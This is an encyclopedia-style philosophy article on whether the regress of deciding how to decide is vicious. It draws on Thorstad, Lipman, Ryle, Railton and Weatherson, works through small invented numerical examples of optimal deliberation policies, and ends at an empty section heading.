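# Is the regress of deciding how to decide vicious? Computing the best way to deliberate versus behaving optimally

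## How deciding how to decide leads to a regress

The regress of deciding how to decide is a problem in decision theory and the philosophy of rationality. Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible person does not think for as long as she can about every choice. She has to decide how much thought to give each one, and what kind. But that decision is also a choice, which she can make well or badly, and if it too deserves thought, she must decide how much. The series seems to have no natural end. Philosophers call an infinite regress vicious when it shows that something is wrong with the claim that generates it, and harmless otherwise. The claim here sounds modest. It is that a rational agent (anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a machine) takes into account the time and effort that thinking takes.

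People routinely decide how to decide. *Second-Order Decisions* (2023), the opening chapter of *Decisions about Decisions*, lists the strategies they use: adopting rules, handing the matter to someone else, taking small steps, or simply picking. The strategies differ in when they require effort and from whom. Drawing up a household budget takes an evening but means less thought while shopping. Picking a jar from the shelf takes almost no effort at any stage, and delegating a choice takes little effort from the person who delegates because somebody else does the work. A deliberation policy is a rule or disposition that fixes when an agent thinks, by what method, and when it stops.

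### Utility and the cost of deciding

Decision theorists use a number called utility to measure how well things go for an agent. Its meaning depends on who is using it. *Resource Rationality* (Icard 2023), a formal study of rational thought under limited resources, gives several readings: a score that an experimenter sets for a task, an organism's number of offspring, pleasure, the ranking of options that an agent's choices reveal, or how good an outcome is in absolute terms. The utility belongs to the agent in any meaningful sense on only some of these readings. The agent also need not represent it explicitly, since a bird can do well or badly at raising chicks with no notion of fitness.

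Expected utility is the average utility of an option, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If every euro is worth the same to the agent, the bet has an expected value of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = €5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected value falls to zero. An agent who wants more money should choose the first bet over the second.

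Now suppose the two bets are in identical envelopes, and the agent can tell them apart only by reading several pages of small print. Reading has a decision cost, the time, effort or money spent on making a decision rather than carrying it out. Choosing an envelope blind brings €2.50 on average, and choosing after reading brings €5, so reading is worthwhile only if it costs the agent less than €2.50. An agent who reads at a cost of €4 is left with €1 on average, €1.50 less than if she had chosen blind.

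In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight described a boy who picks berries and has to judge when another handful is no longer worth the effort. The boy does not deliberate very far, and Knight did not fault him for it. He made the general point that "the rational thing to do is to be irrational" when deliberation and estimation are more trouble than they are worth.

Thorstad (2022) writes in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* that the remark sounds uncomfortably paradoxical. It sounds less so once we ask which decision each of Knight's two adjectives describes. The boy faces an object-level decision about what to do in the world, in this case how many berries to pick. He also faces a higher-level decision about how to make the first one, either by estimating carefully or by going by feel. Going by feel may be the rational method even if it leaves him with a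 few berries too many. Thorstad bases his own solution on judging the levels separately.

The envelope example, however, left out the cost of calculation. To find out that the reading is worthwhile only below €2.50, somebody had to work out two averages and compare them. With two small bets this takes a few seconds, but in a harder case it could easily cost more than the reading itself. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this difficulty in 1967, in a passage that the economist Lipman (1991) set at the head of *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. Savage imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. Standard expected utility theory assumes that people act on all the logical implications of what they know, and the digit is one of those implications. To comply with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage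 asked whether the theory could make allowance for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

### The savings example

Thorstad starts the series with the decision of how much money to save for retirement this year. In the simplest version, the options are sums of money, and a model assigns probabilities to the effects of saving each sum. He calls this problem D0.

D0 leaves out the process of deliberation people use to arrive at a figure. Deliberating takes time and effort, and people have some say in which process they use. A fuller description, D1, therefore adds procedures for arriving at a figure. People also have ways of selecting a procedure, which psychologists study as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Adding those gives D2. Adding ways of choosing among the ways of selecting gives D3, and so on.

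| Problem | What it adds to the agent's options | For instance |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | Sums to save | Put away $6,000 |
| D1 | Procedures for arriving at a sum | Work through a spreadsheet |
| D2 | Ways of selecting a procedure | Use whatever worked best in past years |
| D3 | Ways of choosing how to select | Spend ten minutes asking whether past years are a good guide |

Each problem keeps the options of the one before it, so a saver who faces D3 can still name a figure immediately, without deliberating. The hierarchy makes every form of deliberation an option but does not by itself require any.

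The reason for moving from D0 to D1 is also a reason to keep going. D1 improved on D0 because D0 omitted options the saver has and costs she bears. D1 likewise omits options and costs that D2 includes, and D2 omits some that D3 includes. Anyone who accepts the first enlargement for this reason therefore needs to explain why they refuse the next.

Lipman reaches a similar series by starting from uncertainty. In his example, an agent receives $100 for choosing one action. A second action pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The agent has been given this rule, so in one sense he knows what the second action pays, but in another sense he has no idea. He could try to compute the answer, but he may be unsure whether his calculator can do it or how long it would take. He could buy a book of algorithms or learn a new programming language, but he may be unsure about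 the value of those too, and the same problem arises for every other way of resolving his uncertainty.

Lipman worried about how some of his fellow economists explained people's imperfect choices. They supposed that finding the best action takes effort, and that people therefore use the decision procedure that best balances this effort against the benefits of a better choice. This looks inconsistent, because it assumes that people can find the best procedure without effort even though finding the best action takes too much. Supposing that people use an optimal procedure to choose an imperfect one only raises the same question about how they found the optimal procedure. An economist could instead stipulate directly how people behave, but could then be accused of making up the stipulation to suit the case.

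### Three problems with one name

Thorstad rightly speaks of a family of regress problems, because at least three different difficulties are called "the regress". People arguing about it sometimes mistake two of them for a single problem.

One regress concerns calculation. Suppose an agent may use a method only after working out that it is the best one available. Before settling on a sum, the saver must work out the best procedure for settling on sums. There are different methods for doing that too, so she must first work out which of them is best, and so on at each further level. She needs each result before she can begin the task below it, but there is no top level to start from, so she never settles on a sum. In a well-known argument, Gilbert Ryle used a regress of this form against the idea that an intelligent act must always follow an intelligent act of thinking. Thorstad also expects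 the effort of solving each successive problem to grow rapidly while the benefits of the added complexity soon diminish, so going up even a few levels may not be worthwhile.

A second difficulty, about describing the agent's problem, remains even without the claim about what an agent must do in its head. Lipman says explicitly that his agent does not have to think through an infinite sequence. The sequence arises when the modeller tries to write down everything the agent could do and how each option looks to the agent. Thorstad likewise presents his hierarchy as a claim about the problem people face, and leaves open how they represent it. The description may never be complete, since a complete one would have to list every option, including every way the agent has of resolving its doubts about the options on the list. That is easy for an agent with no doubts or no means of resolving them.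 For anyone in between, whose rationality is limited in an interesting way, it is far from obvious that the list can be completed.

An open list matters because "best" means best among some set of options. If every set leaves out options the agent has, it is unclear what the best option would be, however clever or quick the agent is. Lipman answers that a complete description does exist. But Thorstad points out that anyone who accepts such a description still has to show that the problem it describes has a rational solution, and he doubts that a problem with infinitely many levels has much to do with the problems limited agents face.

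The third difficulty is about justification, and Lin states it clearly in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*. Whenever people make a decision, they consider some alternatives and leave out others, and they apply one decision rule rather than another. One can ask whether that was the right way to decide, which is a higher-order decision problem, and whatever settles that problem is open to the same question. In daily life people stop asking at some finite point. Lin takes that for granted and asks what would make it rational to stop there.

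This problem can arise without a long calculation. A saver might use a spreadsheet because it was already open on her screen, and so stop at D1 immediately. A friend can still ask why that was a reasonable way to decide, and if she replies that spreadsheets have served her well, the friend can ask why a track record is the right thing to go by. If a choice of method can be justified only by a further justified choice, then the chain of choices either never ends or ends in one that nothing justifies. Theorists of knowledge face the same structure when they ask what supports a belief, and then what supports that support.

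Solving one of these problems need not solve the others. For example, a man who saves a tenth of his salary every year because he always has avoids the infinite series of calculations, since he only has to divide by ten. But a modeller must still decide whether to count reconsidering the habit, or the various ways of reconsidering it, among the man's options. It also remains to be shown that habit was a reasonable way for him to decide how much to save.

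The same gap appears in a proposal that Thorstad attributes to Jon Elster, which is that the agent should at some level stop deliberating and act. Elster thought the agent should do this by satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, such as the first hotel room under $150 with breakfast included. This is sound advice for someone who cannot stop thinking. Thorstad agrees that people should make decisions at some level without deliberating about them further, but objects that a solution has to argue for this claim rather than assume it. Satisficing does not supply the argument, because someone has to decide what counts as good enough and in what order to look at the rooms, and people often deliberate about both.

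Solving the problem of description does not solve the problems of calculation and justification either. If Lipman is right that a complete list of the agent's options exists, a modeller could say which option on it the agent perceives as best. That would not show whether a person could find that option by calculation, or whether someone who acted without looking for it was justified in doing so. Conversely, someone might have a good reason to stop at the second level without knowing whether the full hierarchy has a consistent description.

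The easiest mistake is to confuse calculation with justification by moving from "there must be a good reason for using this method" to "the agent must first have worked out that reason". The second claim is much stronger, because a reason can hold even if nobody has worked it out. Whether such a reason is enough for rationality is a further question, and it distinguishes two kinds of agent.

A calculating agent works out which deliberation policy is best and then follows it. A matching agent deliberates as the best policy prescribes without having worked out that it is best. If rationality requires a calculating agent, the saver must also work out the best way to choose a policy, then the best way to make that choice, and so on without end. If being a matching agent is sufficient, she can save her money without this regress, though someone may still ask what, apart from luck, makes her way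 of deciding rational.

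## What makes an infinite regress vicious

If it is raining, then it is true that it is raining, it is true that it is true that it is raining, and so on without end. Nobody concludes from this series that it cannot be raining. Gratton (1997) cites a similar series in *What is an Infinite Regress Argument?* and notes that people do not generally use it to prove anything.

An infinite series therefore does not count against a claim by itself. On Gratton's analysis, a general claim and a starting case together generate the series, and further premises must show that the series leads to something unacceptable, usually a falsehood. If they do, the regress is vicious, and we must reject at least one of the claims that generated it.

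Whether a regress is vicious depends on what we already know about the things in it, so its logical form does not settle the question. Every natural number has a successor, so there are infinitely many numbers, and hardly anyone objects. The claim that every event has an earlier event as its cause generates a series of the same form, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives empirical grounds for doubting it. If time began with the Big Bang, infinitely many events must fit into a finite past, with ever shorter gaps between them, and there is some reason to think that no change can happen in less than a certain minimum time. The philosopher Romane Clark tried to identify a class of vicious regresses by their form, but Gratton objects that Clark's test would make the number series vicious too.

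### How a regress does its damage

Sometimes the claims that generate a regress contradict each other. The standard example is the Third Man argument against Plato's theory of Forms. According to the theory, large things are large because they share in a Form, Largeness. Largeness is itself large, and a Form is always distinct from the things that share in it. So Largeness and the other large things must all share in a second Form, which is also large, and then all of these must share in a third, and so on. But the theory's three claims are inconsistent even without the regress, because if Largeness is large, it must share in Largeness and so be distinct from itself. Gratton adds that Plato allowed only one Form of Largeness, so the second one already contradicts the theory, and he calls the rest of such a regress superfluous.

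Other regresses are vicious because somebody would have to finish infinitely many tasks before doing anything. Gratton takes an example from a jurisprudence textbook. If every political authority were subordinate to a higher one, and a law passed at any level also had to pass at every level above, no law would ever pass. Since laws do pass, some authority must be subordinate to none. The argument depends on the requirement of approval from above, because laws could pass in an endless hierarchy if each authority could legislate alone.

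A regress can also leave a property unexplained because each thing borrows it from the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a bag of sugar that Anne borrowed from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on. If the chain ends, Anne's sugar came from the last person, who is now a bag short. If it never ends, Anne has a bag of sugar but nobody is short of one, so where it came from is unexplained. The puzzle would remain even if all the borrowing happened at once.

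Philosophers disagree about how bad this is. Graham Priest imagines an endless row of objects, each of which becomes active only if the one before it activates it. If they are all active, each object's activity is explained by the object before it. But they could equally all have been passive, and nothing in the row explains why they are not. Ricki Bliss concludes from similar cases that a regress may be vicious as an answer to one question and harmless as an answer to another. Priest's regress explains why a particular object is active, but not why any of them are.

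It also matters whether each item really gets the property from the next one. Bob Hale calls an explanation transmissive if it relies on the next item having the same property. For example, a mathematical proof can explain why a theorem could not have been false by deriving it from a premise that could not have been false. Other explanations do not rely on the property in this way. A man who washes a window may be clean himself, but the soap and water make the window clean, so we can explain why it is clean without explaining why he is. Peter Klein defends infinite chains of reasons for belief by arguing that they are not transmissive.

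The series about rain has none of these problems. Its members are consistent, nobody has to assert them all before it can rain, and none depends on a later one for its truth, because the weather makes them all true.

### Ryle's argument against the intellectualist legend

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) aimed to refute several views about the mind by showing that they lead to absurdity. One of them, which he called the "intellectualist legend", was that people act intelligently by first thinking about how to act and then doing what they have thought of. Ryle did not list his premises, but Gratton's reconstruction supplies the missing steps. A slightly expanded version of it follows.

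1. An act is intelligent only if it inherits its intelligence from an earlier, intelligent act of planning.
2. An intelligent act of planning is itself an intelligent act, of the kind that premise 1 covers.
3. So before any intelligent act, the agent must have performed infinitely many intelligent acts of planning.
4. Nobody can perform infinitely many acts of planning before acting.
5. So nobody ever acts intelligently.
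6. But people sometimes do act intelligently.
7. So premise 1 or premise 2 is false.

Ryle concluded that premise 1 is false. The word "earlier" is essential to that premise. Gratton points out that a parallel claim, that every teacher learned to teach from another teacher, does not generate an infinite series, because a few teachers could have taught one another. Acts of planning cannot form such a circle if each must come before the act it guides.

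Ryle's regress needs both premises. Without premise 1, a pianist's phrasing could be intelligent even if she planned nothing beforehand, so the regress would not start. Without premise 2, the regress could stop after one step. A plan could make her phrasing intelligent, and something other than planning could make the plan intelligent. Ryle's critics have mostly attacked premise 2.

Kremer (2017), in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*, traces the attack back to a dilemma that Ian Gallie put to Ryle in 1948. If the intellectualist means that intelligence is dependence on an intelligent act of thought, Ryle's argument works, but Gallie found this view so obviously circular that it was scarcely worth refuting. If the intellectualist is instead reporting the fact that practical acts are intelligent only when they result from intelligent thought, the claim need not extend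 to acts of thought, and the regress does not start. Jerry Fodor and later Jason Stanley took the second option and proposed that automatic mechanisms, which are not themselves intelligent, produce the intelligent thought. Stanley also accused Ryle of attacking a straw man.

Kremer clears Ryle of the charge of inventing his opponent by naming people who held positions very close to the one Ryle attacked, among them the philosophers G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing. But this does not help Ryle against philosophers such as Fodor and Stanley, who can agree that intelligent action depends on thought and still deny that the thought depends on a further thought.

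Ryle foresaw another reply to the regress, that the agent knows the relevant rules only implicitly and so does not have to stop and consider them. He answered that someone can acknowledge the rules explicitly and still perform badly, and implicit knowledge of the same rules cannot explain why. He also remarked that people often plan shrewdly and then act stupidly. This is a problem for the legend even without a regress, since an act that got its intelligence solely from a good plan should not be stupid.

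### Mongin's objection

Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, objects to the last step of Ryle's argument. Ryle wrote that the regress is infinite "and this reduces to absurdity the theory", as if infinity were enough to refute it. Mongin observes that this reasoning would refute every theory of rational choice, satisficing as well as optimisation, because they all describe choice as guided by some prior process. He also gives two ideas from game theory that generate infinite series and that nobody rejects for that reason.

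Game theorists usually assume that the rules of a game are common knowledge. Each player knows the rules, knows that the others know them, knows that the others know that she knows them, and so on. No finite number of these levels captures the whole assumption, but Robert Aumann also gave a definition that doesn't use levels, which a small example illustrates. Suppose there are four possible situations. Ann cannot tell situation 1 from situation 2, Bob cannot tell 2 from 3, and they can tell all the others apart. If a rule holds only in situations 1 and 2, then in situation 1 both players know that it holds. But Ann cannot exclude situation 2, where Bob could not exclude 3, so she does not know that Bob knows.

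We can test for common knowledge by grouping the situations into the smallest blocks such that neither player confuses a situation inside a block with one outside it. Here the blocks are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. A rule is common knowledge in situation 1 if it holds in every situation in the first block, so we can check three situations instead of answering infinitely many questions about what the players know about each other's knowledge.

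Mongin's other example is rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable for one player if it is a best reply to some strategy of the other player, which is itself a best reply to some strategy of the first, and so on. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match, and Bob wins if they differ. Heads is Ann's best reply if Bob plays heads. Bob would play heads if he expected tails from Ann, Ann would play tails if she expected tails from Bob, and Bob would play tails if he expected heads from Ann, which returns us to the start. Mongin notes that the series is truly infinite only when the players have infinitely many strategies, for instance when they can play heads with any probability.

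This definition also has an equivalent that does not mention an endless series. It requires a set of strategies for each player such that every strategy in one set is a best reply to some strategy in the other. In the coin game, the sets {heads, tails} for Ann and {heads, tails} for Bob immediately satisfy this condition.

These examples show that a regress can be infinite without being absurd. They are a weaker reply to the full argument, because premise 4 concerns acts of planning that an agent must carry out beforehand, and neither example requires anyone to perform a series of acts. Common knowledge is a state the players are in, and Ann's strategy is rationalizable because of the payoffs, whether or not she has thought about the chain of replies.

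The appeal to restatement has the same limitation. An intellectualist could also avoid mentioning infinity by saying that an act is intelligent if it belongs to a set of the agent's acts in which every member follows an earlier act of planning from the same set. But no finite set meets this condition, because one of its acts would have to come first, so the agent would still need to have performed infinitely many acts.

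Elsewhere in the paper, Mongin questions whether infinitely many stages of reasoning are too many for a person. The stages might become short enough that their total time is finite. For example, if the first stage takes one minute and each later stage takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two minutes. But this works only for an agent whose thoughts can become arbitrarily short, and human thoughts presumably cannot.

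One version of Ryle's argument does without premise 4 and applies even to an infinitely fast agent. Ryle wrote that on the intellectualist view an act inherits "all its title to intelligence" from planning. If each plan in turn gets all its intelligence from an earlier plan, then intelligence is like Anne's sugar, and the agent's speed does not explain where it came from. Rationalizability is a better counterexample to this version, since whether a strategy is rationalizable does depend on whether the next one is. But game theorists use the term to pick out strategies that a player could defend with a consistent story about her opponent. They do not use the chain to explain where rationality comes from, whereas the intellectualist Ryle had in mind was trying to explain what makes any act intelligent.

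### The regress of deciding how to decide

The calculation form of the regress is Ryle's argument with planning replaced by calculating the best method. It is vicious for anyone who believes both that every method, including the methods used for calculating, needs such a calculation first and that people sometimes decide rationally. A sceptic could accept that nobody ever decides rationally, but for everyone else the obvious premise to drop is the one that demands prior calculation. The agent could then still attempt infinitely many calculations, but this would be harmless because she would not have to complete all of them before deciding.

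A modeller describing the agent's problem faces no such queue of tasks. An endless series of problems D0, D1, D2 and so on is no more objectionable in itself than an endless series of numbers. It becomes vicious if we add that an option is rational only if it is best on a complete list, and that no complete list exists. No option would then be rational. The result is the same if there is a complete list but, as Thorstad warned might happen, no rational solution.

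The inconsistency Lipman saw in his fellow economists' explanation is a different kind of problem, closer to the one with Plato's Forms. It appears at the second level, so the higher levels are superfluous.

The series of problems may also be finite. Gratton discusses William Poundstone's puzzle about a map of the United States half as wide as the country. Spread out on the ground, the map would be so large that an accurate map should show it. So the map must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, apparently without end. Gratton points out that the pictures keep shrinking until one is too small to count as a geographical feature, and the reason for adding the first picture no longer applies. Similarly, a modeller adds procedures to the saver's options because the saver has them and using them takes resources. If at some level the saver has no further ways of choosing, the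 modeller has nothing left to add.

Whether the regress of justification is vicious depends on whether a choice of method gets all its justification from a further justified choice. If it does, every choice in an endless chain has support, but we cannot explain why any of them is justified at all. This problem comes from the premise that justification must be inherited. Someone who rejects that premise might say that the saver's spreadsheet is a reasonable method because it tends to produce good figures. Her friend can still ask whether a track record is the right thing to go by, but the saver can be justified without having an answer. An opponent will reply that good results count in her favour only if she was justified in relying on them, which makes her justification inherited again.

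## Calculating the best deliberation policy and simply having it

The saver who used a spreadsheet because it was already open never asked whether another method would serve her better. But given her income, the quality of her figures and how much she values an evening, some ways of deciding how much to save leave her better off on average than others, whether or not anyone works out which.

Suppose a deliberation policy π covers a range of situations. In each situation s, the agent who has the policy does something after a certain amount of thinking. Let u(π, s) be the utility of what she does, c(π, s) the decision cost in the same units, and p(s) the probability of the situation. The value of the policy is then

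V(π) = Σ p(s) × [u(π, s) − c(π, s)],

where Σ adds up the results for all the situations. A policy is optimal if no policy available to the agent has a higher value. Several policies can tie for first place.

In this definition, calculation matters only because it lowers the value of policies that involve it. A policy that the saver picked up from her mother has the same value as if she had worked it out on paper, though working it out would have taken her extra effort.

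The definition covers only available policies, so it does not require the impossible. Naming the ideal sum instantly every year would beat any other policy, but no person can have that policy. Railton (1984) counts an act as available to someone who would succeed in performing it if he tried. He adds that in the short run people usually have less control over their motives than over their overt behaviour. Dispositions to deliberate are probably like motives in this respect. A saver cannot become patient within a few days, so which policies are available to her depends on how long she has to acquire one.

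Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, a survey for artificial intelligence researchers, warned that a computation's average running time may not reflect how useful it is. One method might take six minutes every time, while another takes no time on nine occasions out of ten and an hour on the tenth. Both average six minutes, but only the first is safe for someone whose train leaves in ten minutes. The formula allows for this if c measures what the time is worth to the agent in each situation, rather than the number of minutes.

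The definition is useful only if some policy is best. Doyle notes that with finitely many options and consistent preferences, at least one option is always best. An infinite list of options may have no best one, which was Thorstad's worry about the full hierarchy of problems. An agent would then have no best policy to calculate or match.

### Doyle's stopped clock

In economic theory, a choice is rational if the agent prefers no alternative to it, whether or not she has computed this. Doyle calls a choice explicitly rational if the agent makes it by calculating and comparing the alternatives, and implicitly rational if it is the best one but she reached it in some other way.

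Doyle says that a fixed rule that gives one answer in all circumstances produces a rational choice whenever that answer happens to be the best, just as a stopped clock is right twice a day. He also describes a traveller with a like-minded but more knowledgeable companion. Assuming the companion acts rationally, the traveller can copy whatever the companion does without thinking much about it.

Doyle puts both cases under one label, but they are different. The clock's hands have no connection with the time, whereas a knowledgeable companion takes another street when the usual one is closed, and the traveller follows. The traveller also makes good choices with little effort because somebody else does the thinking. If the companion worked out the best way to see Rome, a calculation took place, though the traveller didn't have to do it.

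An implicitly rational agent may still think a great deal. Suppose an accountant, from long habit, spends two hours on a spreadsheet before any large purchase. Her choice of what to buy is explicitly rational, because she calculates it. If two hours with a spreadsheet is also the best way to decide on large purchases, and she never worked that out, then she is a matching agent.

### Standards and procedures in ethics

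Moral philosophers had drawn a parallel distinction two decades earlier. Act-utilitarianism is the view that an act is right if no alternative would do more good. Critics objected that trying to apply this view leads to difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that these critics had not separated an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions.

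One of the paradoxes is the regress of calculation. Bales (1973) describes its utilitarian form in the Polish article *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?*. Comparing the consequences of acts is itself an act, so its consequences need comparing too. Utilitarians usually answered that people can rely on rules of thumb, such as keeping their promises. Critics replied that the agent must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule or consider the case on its merits. If she doesn't think about this, it is hard to see what justifies following the rule, but if she does, the regress returns.

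Bales thought that both sides had mistakenly inferred a procedure from a standard of correctness. The standard "An act is right if it does the most good" does not imply the procedure "Before acting, compare the consequences of your options." Right acts could be those that do the most good even if comparing consequences is a hopeless way to find them.

He used Plato's *Euthyphro* to explain what kind of claim the standard is. Euthyphro proposes that pious things are those all the gods love, and Socrates asks whether they are pious because the gods love them or whether the gods love them because they are pious. A feature that all pious things share need not be what makes them pious. Likewise, even if someone had calculated every optimal deliberation policy, the calculation would not be what made them optimal.

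People easily infer the procedure from the standard. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* observes that it seems natural to suppose that anyone who accepts the standard will also decide by calculating expected values.

Railton made a similar distinction within consequentialism, the wider family of views that judge acts by their results. Subjective consequentialism is the view that people should try to determine which act would do the most good and then do it. Objective consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good, however the agent arrives at it. Railton uses actual results, but says that expected results would serve his argument equally well. He recommends committing to the objective standard and using whatever ways of deciding serve it best. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls such views "indirect utilitarianism".

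Weighing consequences is often a poor way to meet the standard. Some emergencies leave no time for it, and choosing which shoelace to tie first is too trivial to need it. Deliberation can also make the outcome worse. Railton's timid employee knows that he will lose his nerve if he deliberates about asking for a raise. In the formula, his deliberation lowers u as well as adding to c. Railton also imagines an extreme case in which a demon punishes humanity unless people reason as Kant taught. Consequentialists would then have reason, by the objective standard itself, to become Kantians.

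Railton applied this to the question of how long to deliberate. He answered the regress by saying that it is often best not to ask about time at all. People can instead develop standing dispositions to spend more or less time on a decision, depending on how important it seems, how much information they have and how predictable their choice is. Such a disposition is a deliberation policy, and someone who has the best one available is a matching agent.

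However, Railton held that an act can be wrong even if it comes from a good disposition. A person who has learned to help promptly in emergencies will occasionally do something that a moment's thought would have prevented. On his view that act is wrong, but the person was right to develop the disposition, because people cannot acquire one that is prompt in exactly the cases where promptness is best. Similarly, V is an average over situations, so the saver's optimal policy can still lose her money in a particular year, and one bad year does not show that she had the wrong policy.

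### What it costs to find the best row

An invented example shows what difference calculation makes. An agent faces one decision and can deliberate about it in any of the following ways.

| Policy | Result | Decision cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Think by a simple method | 58 | 2 | 56 |
| Compare methods first, then think | 60 | 2 + 3 | 55 |

The simple method is optimal. Comparing methods first improves the result by 2, but the comparison costs 3.

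A matching agent uses the simple method, perhaps out of habit, and gets 56. A calculating agent does not know which row is best, so he spends 4 on working out the table, then chooses the simple method and is left with 52.

His calculation was correct. Working out the table used up 4, so he would now get 46 by acting at once, 52 by the simple method and 51 by comparing methods first. The simple method is still his best choice, but he can no longer get the 56 shown for it in the table. "Work out the table and then use the best row" is itself a policy, and it is not optimal because it yields only 52.

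An agent is not always better off without calculating. Someone who habitually acts at once also avoids the cost of the calculation, but gets only 50. An agent with no idea which row is best could instead choose one at random, without calculating, and would get (50 + 56 + 55) ÷ 3, or about 53.7, on average. With these figures, the calculation improves on a random choice by only about 2.3, which is less than it costs.

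The calculating agent does better if the decision recurs. If he faces it n times and remembers the answer, he averages 56 − 4/n. That is 54 for two decisions, which already beats choosing at random, and 55.96 for a hundred. His average approaches the matching agent's 56 but never reaches it.

### Weatherson's shopper

Weatherson (2024), in *Ties*, describes a shopper named David who buys a can of chickpeas, a bottle of milk and a carton of eggs on his way home from work, each for $5. He takes the nearest can unless it is badly dented or leaking. He reads the sell-by date on the milk, because his shop sometimes has bottles side by side with dates ten days apart. He opens the egg carton and checks the tops of the eggs for cracks. Some of his friends also turn the carton over, but the one time David tried that, the eggs fell on the floor.

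Weatherson treats the stakes as the same for each item, so they do not explain why David takes more care over the eggs. The items differ in how likely a fault is, whether David can detect it and how much trouble it takes to check. Cans of chickpeas are very rarely bad, and David has no easy way to tell which ones are. Milk can go off before its date, but he cannot open a bottle in the shop to smell it, so he checks the date and ignores the remaining risk. To check eggs, he only has to lift the lid. Suppose, to invent another figure, that one carton in fifty has a crack he would see, and that a cracked carton is a total loss. Looking then saves him about $5 ÷ 50, or 10 cents, per carton, which is probably more than a few seconds of his time are worth.

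No two cans are exactly alike. One has a slightly faded label and may be older, and another is a little easier to reach. One can is presumably the best buy by a tiny margin. Weatherson points out that finding out which would take David more effort than the margin is worth, so a shopper who tries to pick the best can will predictably end up worse off.

David could plan his checks in advance. Weatherson discusses the economist Miles Kimball's suggestion that an agent might, once in a long while, think carefully about how carefully to think. For example, the agent might spend an afternoon deciding how long to comparison shop on future trips. This is the calculating agent who spreads his cost of 4 over many decisions. Weatherson objects that David has better things to do with a Saturday afternoon, and that he is rational if he does what he would do after such planning. His dispositions have to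 match the correct solution, but he need not compute it, and his reason for following it need not be that it is correct. Weatherson is explaining what makes David's shopping rational, whereas Milton Friedman used his example of a billiard player who shoots as if he knew the geometry in a debate about predicting behaviour.

The optimal policy is the one with the highest value, and that is the policy David has to match. Spending the imagined afternoon planning is one way to look for it, but he might plan badly. If he wrongly concluded that he should inspect the label of every can, doing so would still not be optimal.

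It is also unclear whether David matches that policy exactly. Some of his friends never open the carton unless it feels sticky underneath. David thinks that makes sense too, and considers himself a little paranoid. They could all be right if looking has different benefits and drawbacks for him than for his friends, for instance because it gives him some peace of mind. Otherwise at least one of them is slightly off the optimum, and calling them all matching agents means that they come close enough.

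### Three grades of matching

David and the stopped clock both get things right without calculating, but David is much more reliable. We can distinguish three grades of matching.

- **Single-case matching:** on one occasion, the agent deliberates as the optimal policy prescribes.
- **Usual-case matching:** she does so across the situations she normally meets.
- **Adaptive matching:** she would also do so if costs or stakes changed and a different policy became best.

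Extending the invented example shows the difference. In the table below, the middle column of figures gives the net values if the simple method becomes slow and costs 10 instead of 2. The last column gives them if the results are worth ten times as much and the decision costs stay the same.

| Policy | Usual conditions | Simple method costs 10 | Results worth ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
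| Act at once | 50 | **50** | 500 |
| Think by a simple method | **56** | 48 | 578 |
| Compare methods first, then think | 55 | 47 | **595** |

An agent who always uses the simple method is a usual-case matcher. But when the method becomes slow, she gets 48 and would have done better to act at once. When the results are worth ten times as much, she misses the 17 she could have gained by comparing methods first. An adaptive agent would switch policies in both cases.

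A clock stopped at three is right at three but nearly always wrong for anyone who consults it throughout the day, so it achieves only single-case matching. The same is true of a deliberator who always acts at once. On a day when the simple method would subtract 10 from his payoff, he does exactly what the best policy prescribes, but on every ordinary day he loses 6.

A fixed rule can do better than this if conditions never vary. Suppose a night watchman looks at a clock stopped at three, but only when he comes on duty, which is always at three. The clock is as good as a working one for him until his shift moves to four. A good record in the usual cases therefore does not show that an agent is adaptive. We have to see what it does when conditions change.

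David seems somewhat adaptive. On Weatherson's account, he should ignore the risk of contamination only while he has no evidence that it is worth considering, and a badly dented can is such evidence. If the shop started taping its egg cartons shut, he would probably do best to feel underneath for stickiness, as some of his friends do. A shopper who kept tearing open every carton out of habit would be following a policy that suited only the old conditions.

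Railton describes a similar requirement on motives. He imagines a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays below his best. The player takes a professional's advice and learns to devote himself to the game for its own sake, and he plays better. He no longer thinks about winning all the time, but he would have given up the new attitude if it had not improved his play. Railton thinks that someone committed to a happy or a good life can be like this. For example, they can act out of love for a friend while being ready to change if this way of living turned out to conflict with the larger aim. He concedes that nobody can guarantee to meet this condition, only try to.

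Being adaptive also has a downside. Suppose the simple method becomes slow on one occasion in twenty, and the agent can find out whether it has only by running a check that lowers her payoff by 1. When the method is slow, the check gains her 2, because she gets 50 instead of 48. Her average gain is therefore 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1, a tenth of what she loses by checking. Her optimal policy is to use the simple method without checking, even though it will be the wrong method one time in twenty. Railton likewise says that refining one's dispositions has downsides of its own. Even an agent with the best available policy will thus fail to adapt to some changes, and we can ask how large or how frequent a change must be before she responds to it.

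The grades describe the range of conditions in which an agent matches the optimum, but not why she matches it. Weatherson wants an agent's rules to track the ideal "non-accidentally", and an agent could in principle match it across a wide range of conditions by luck. The grades don't settle whether she would then be rational.

### Acquiring a policy

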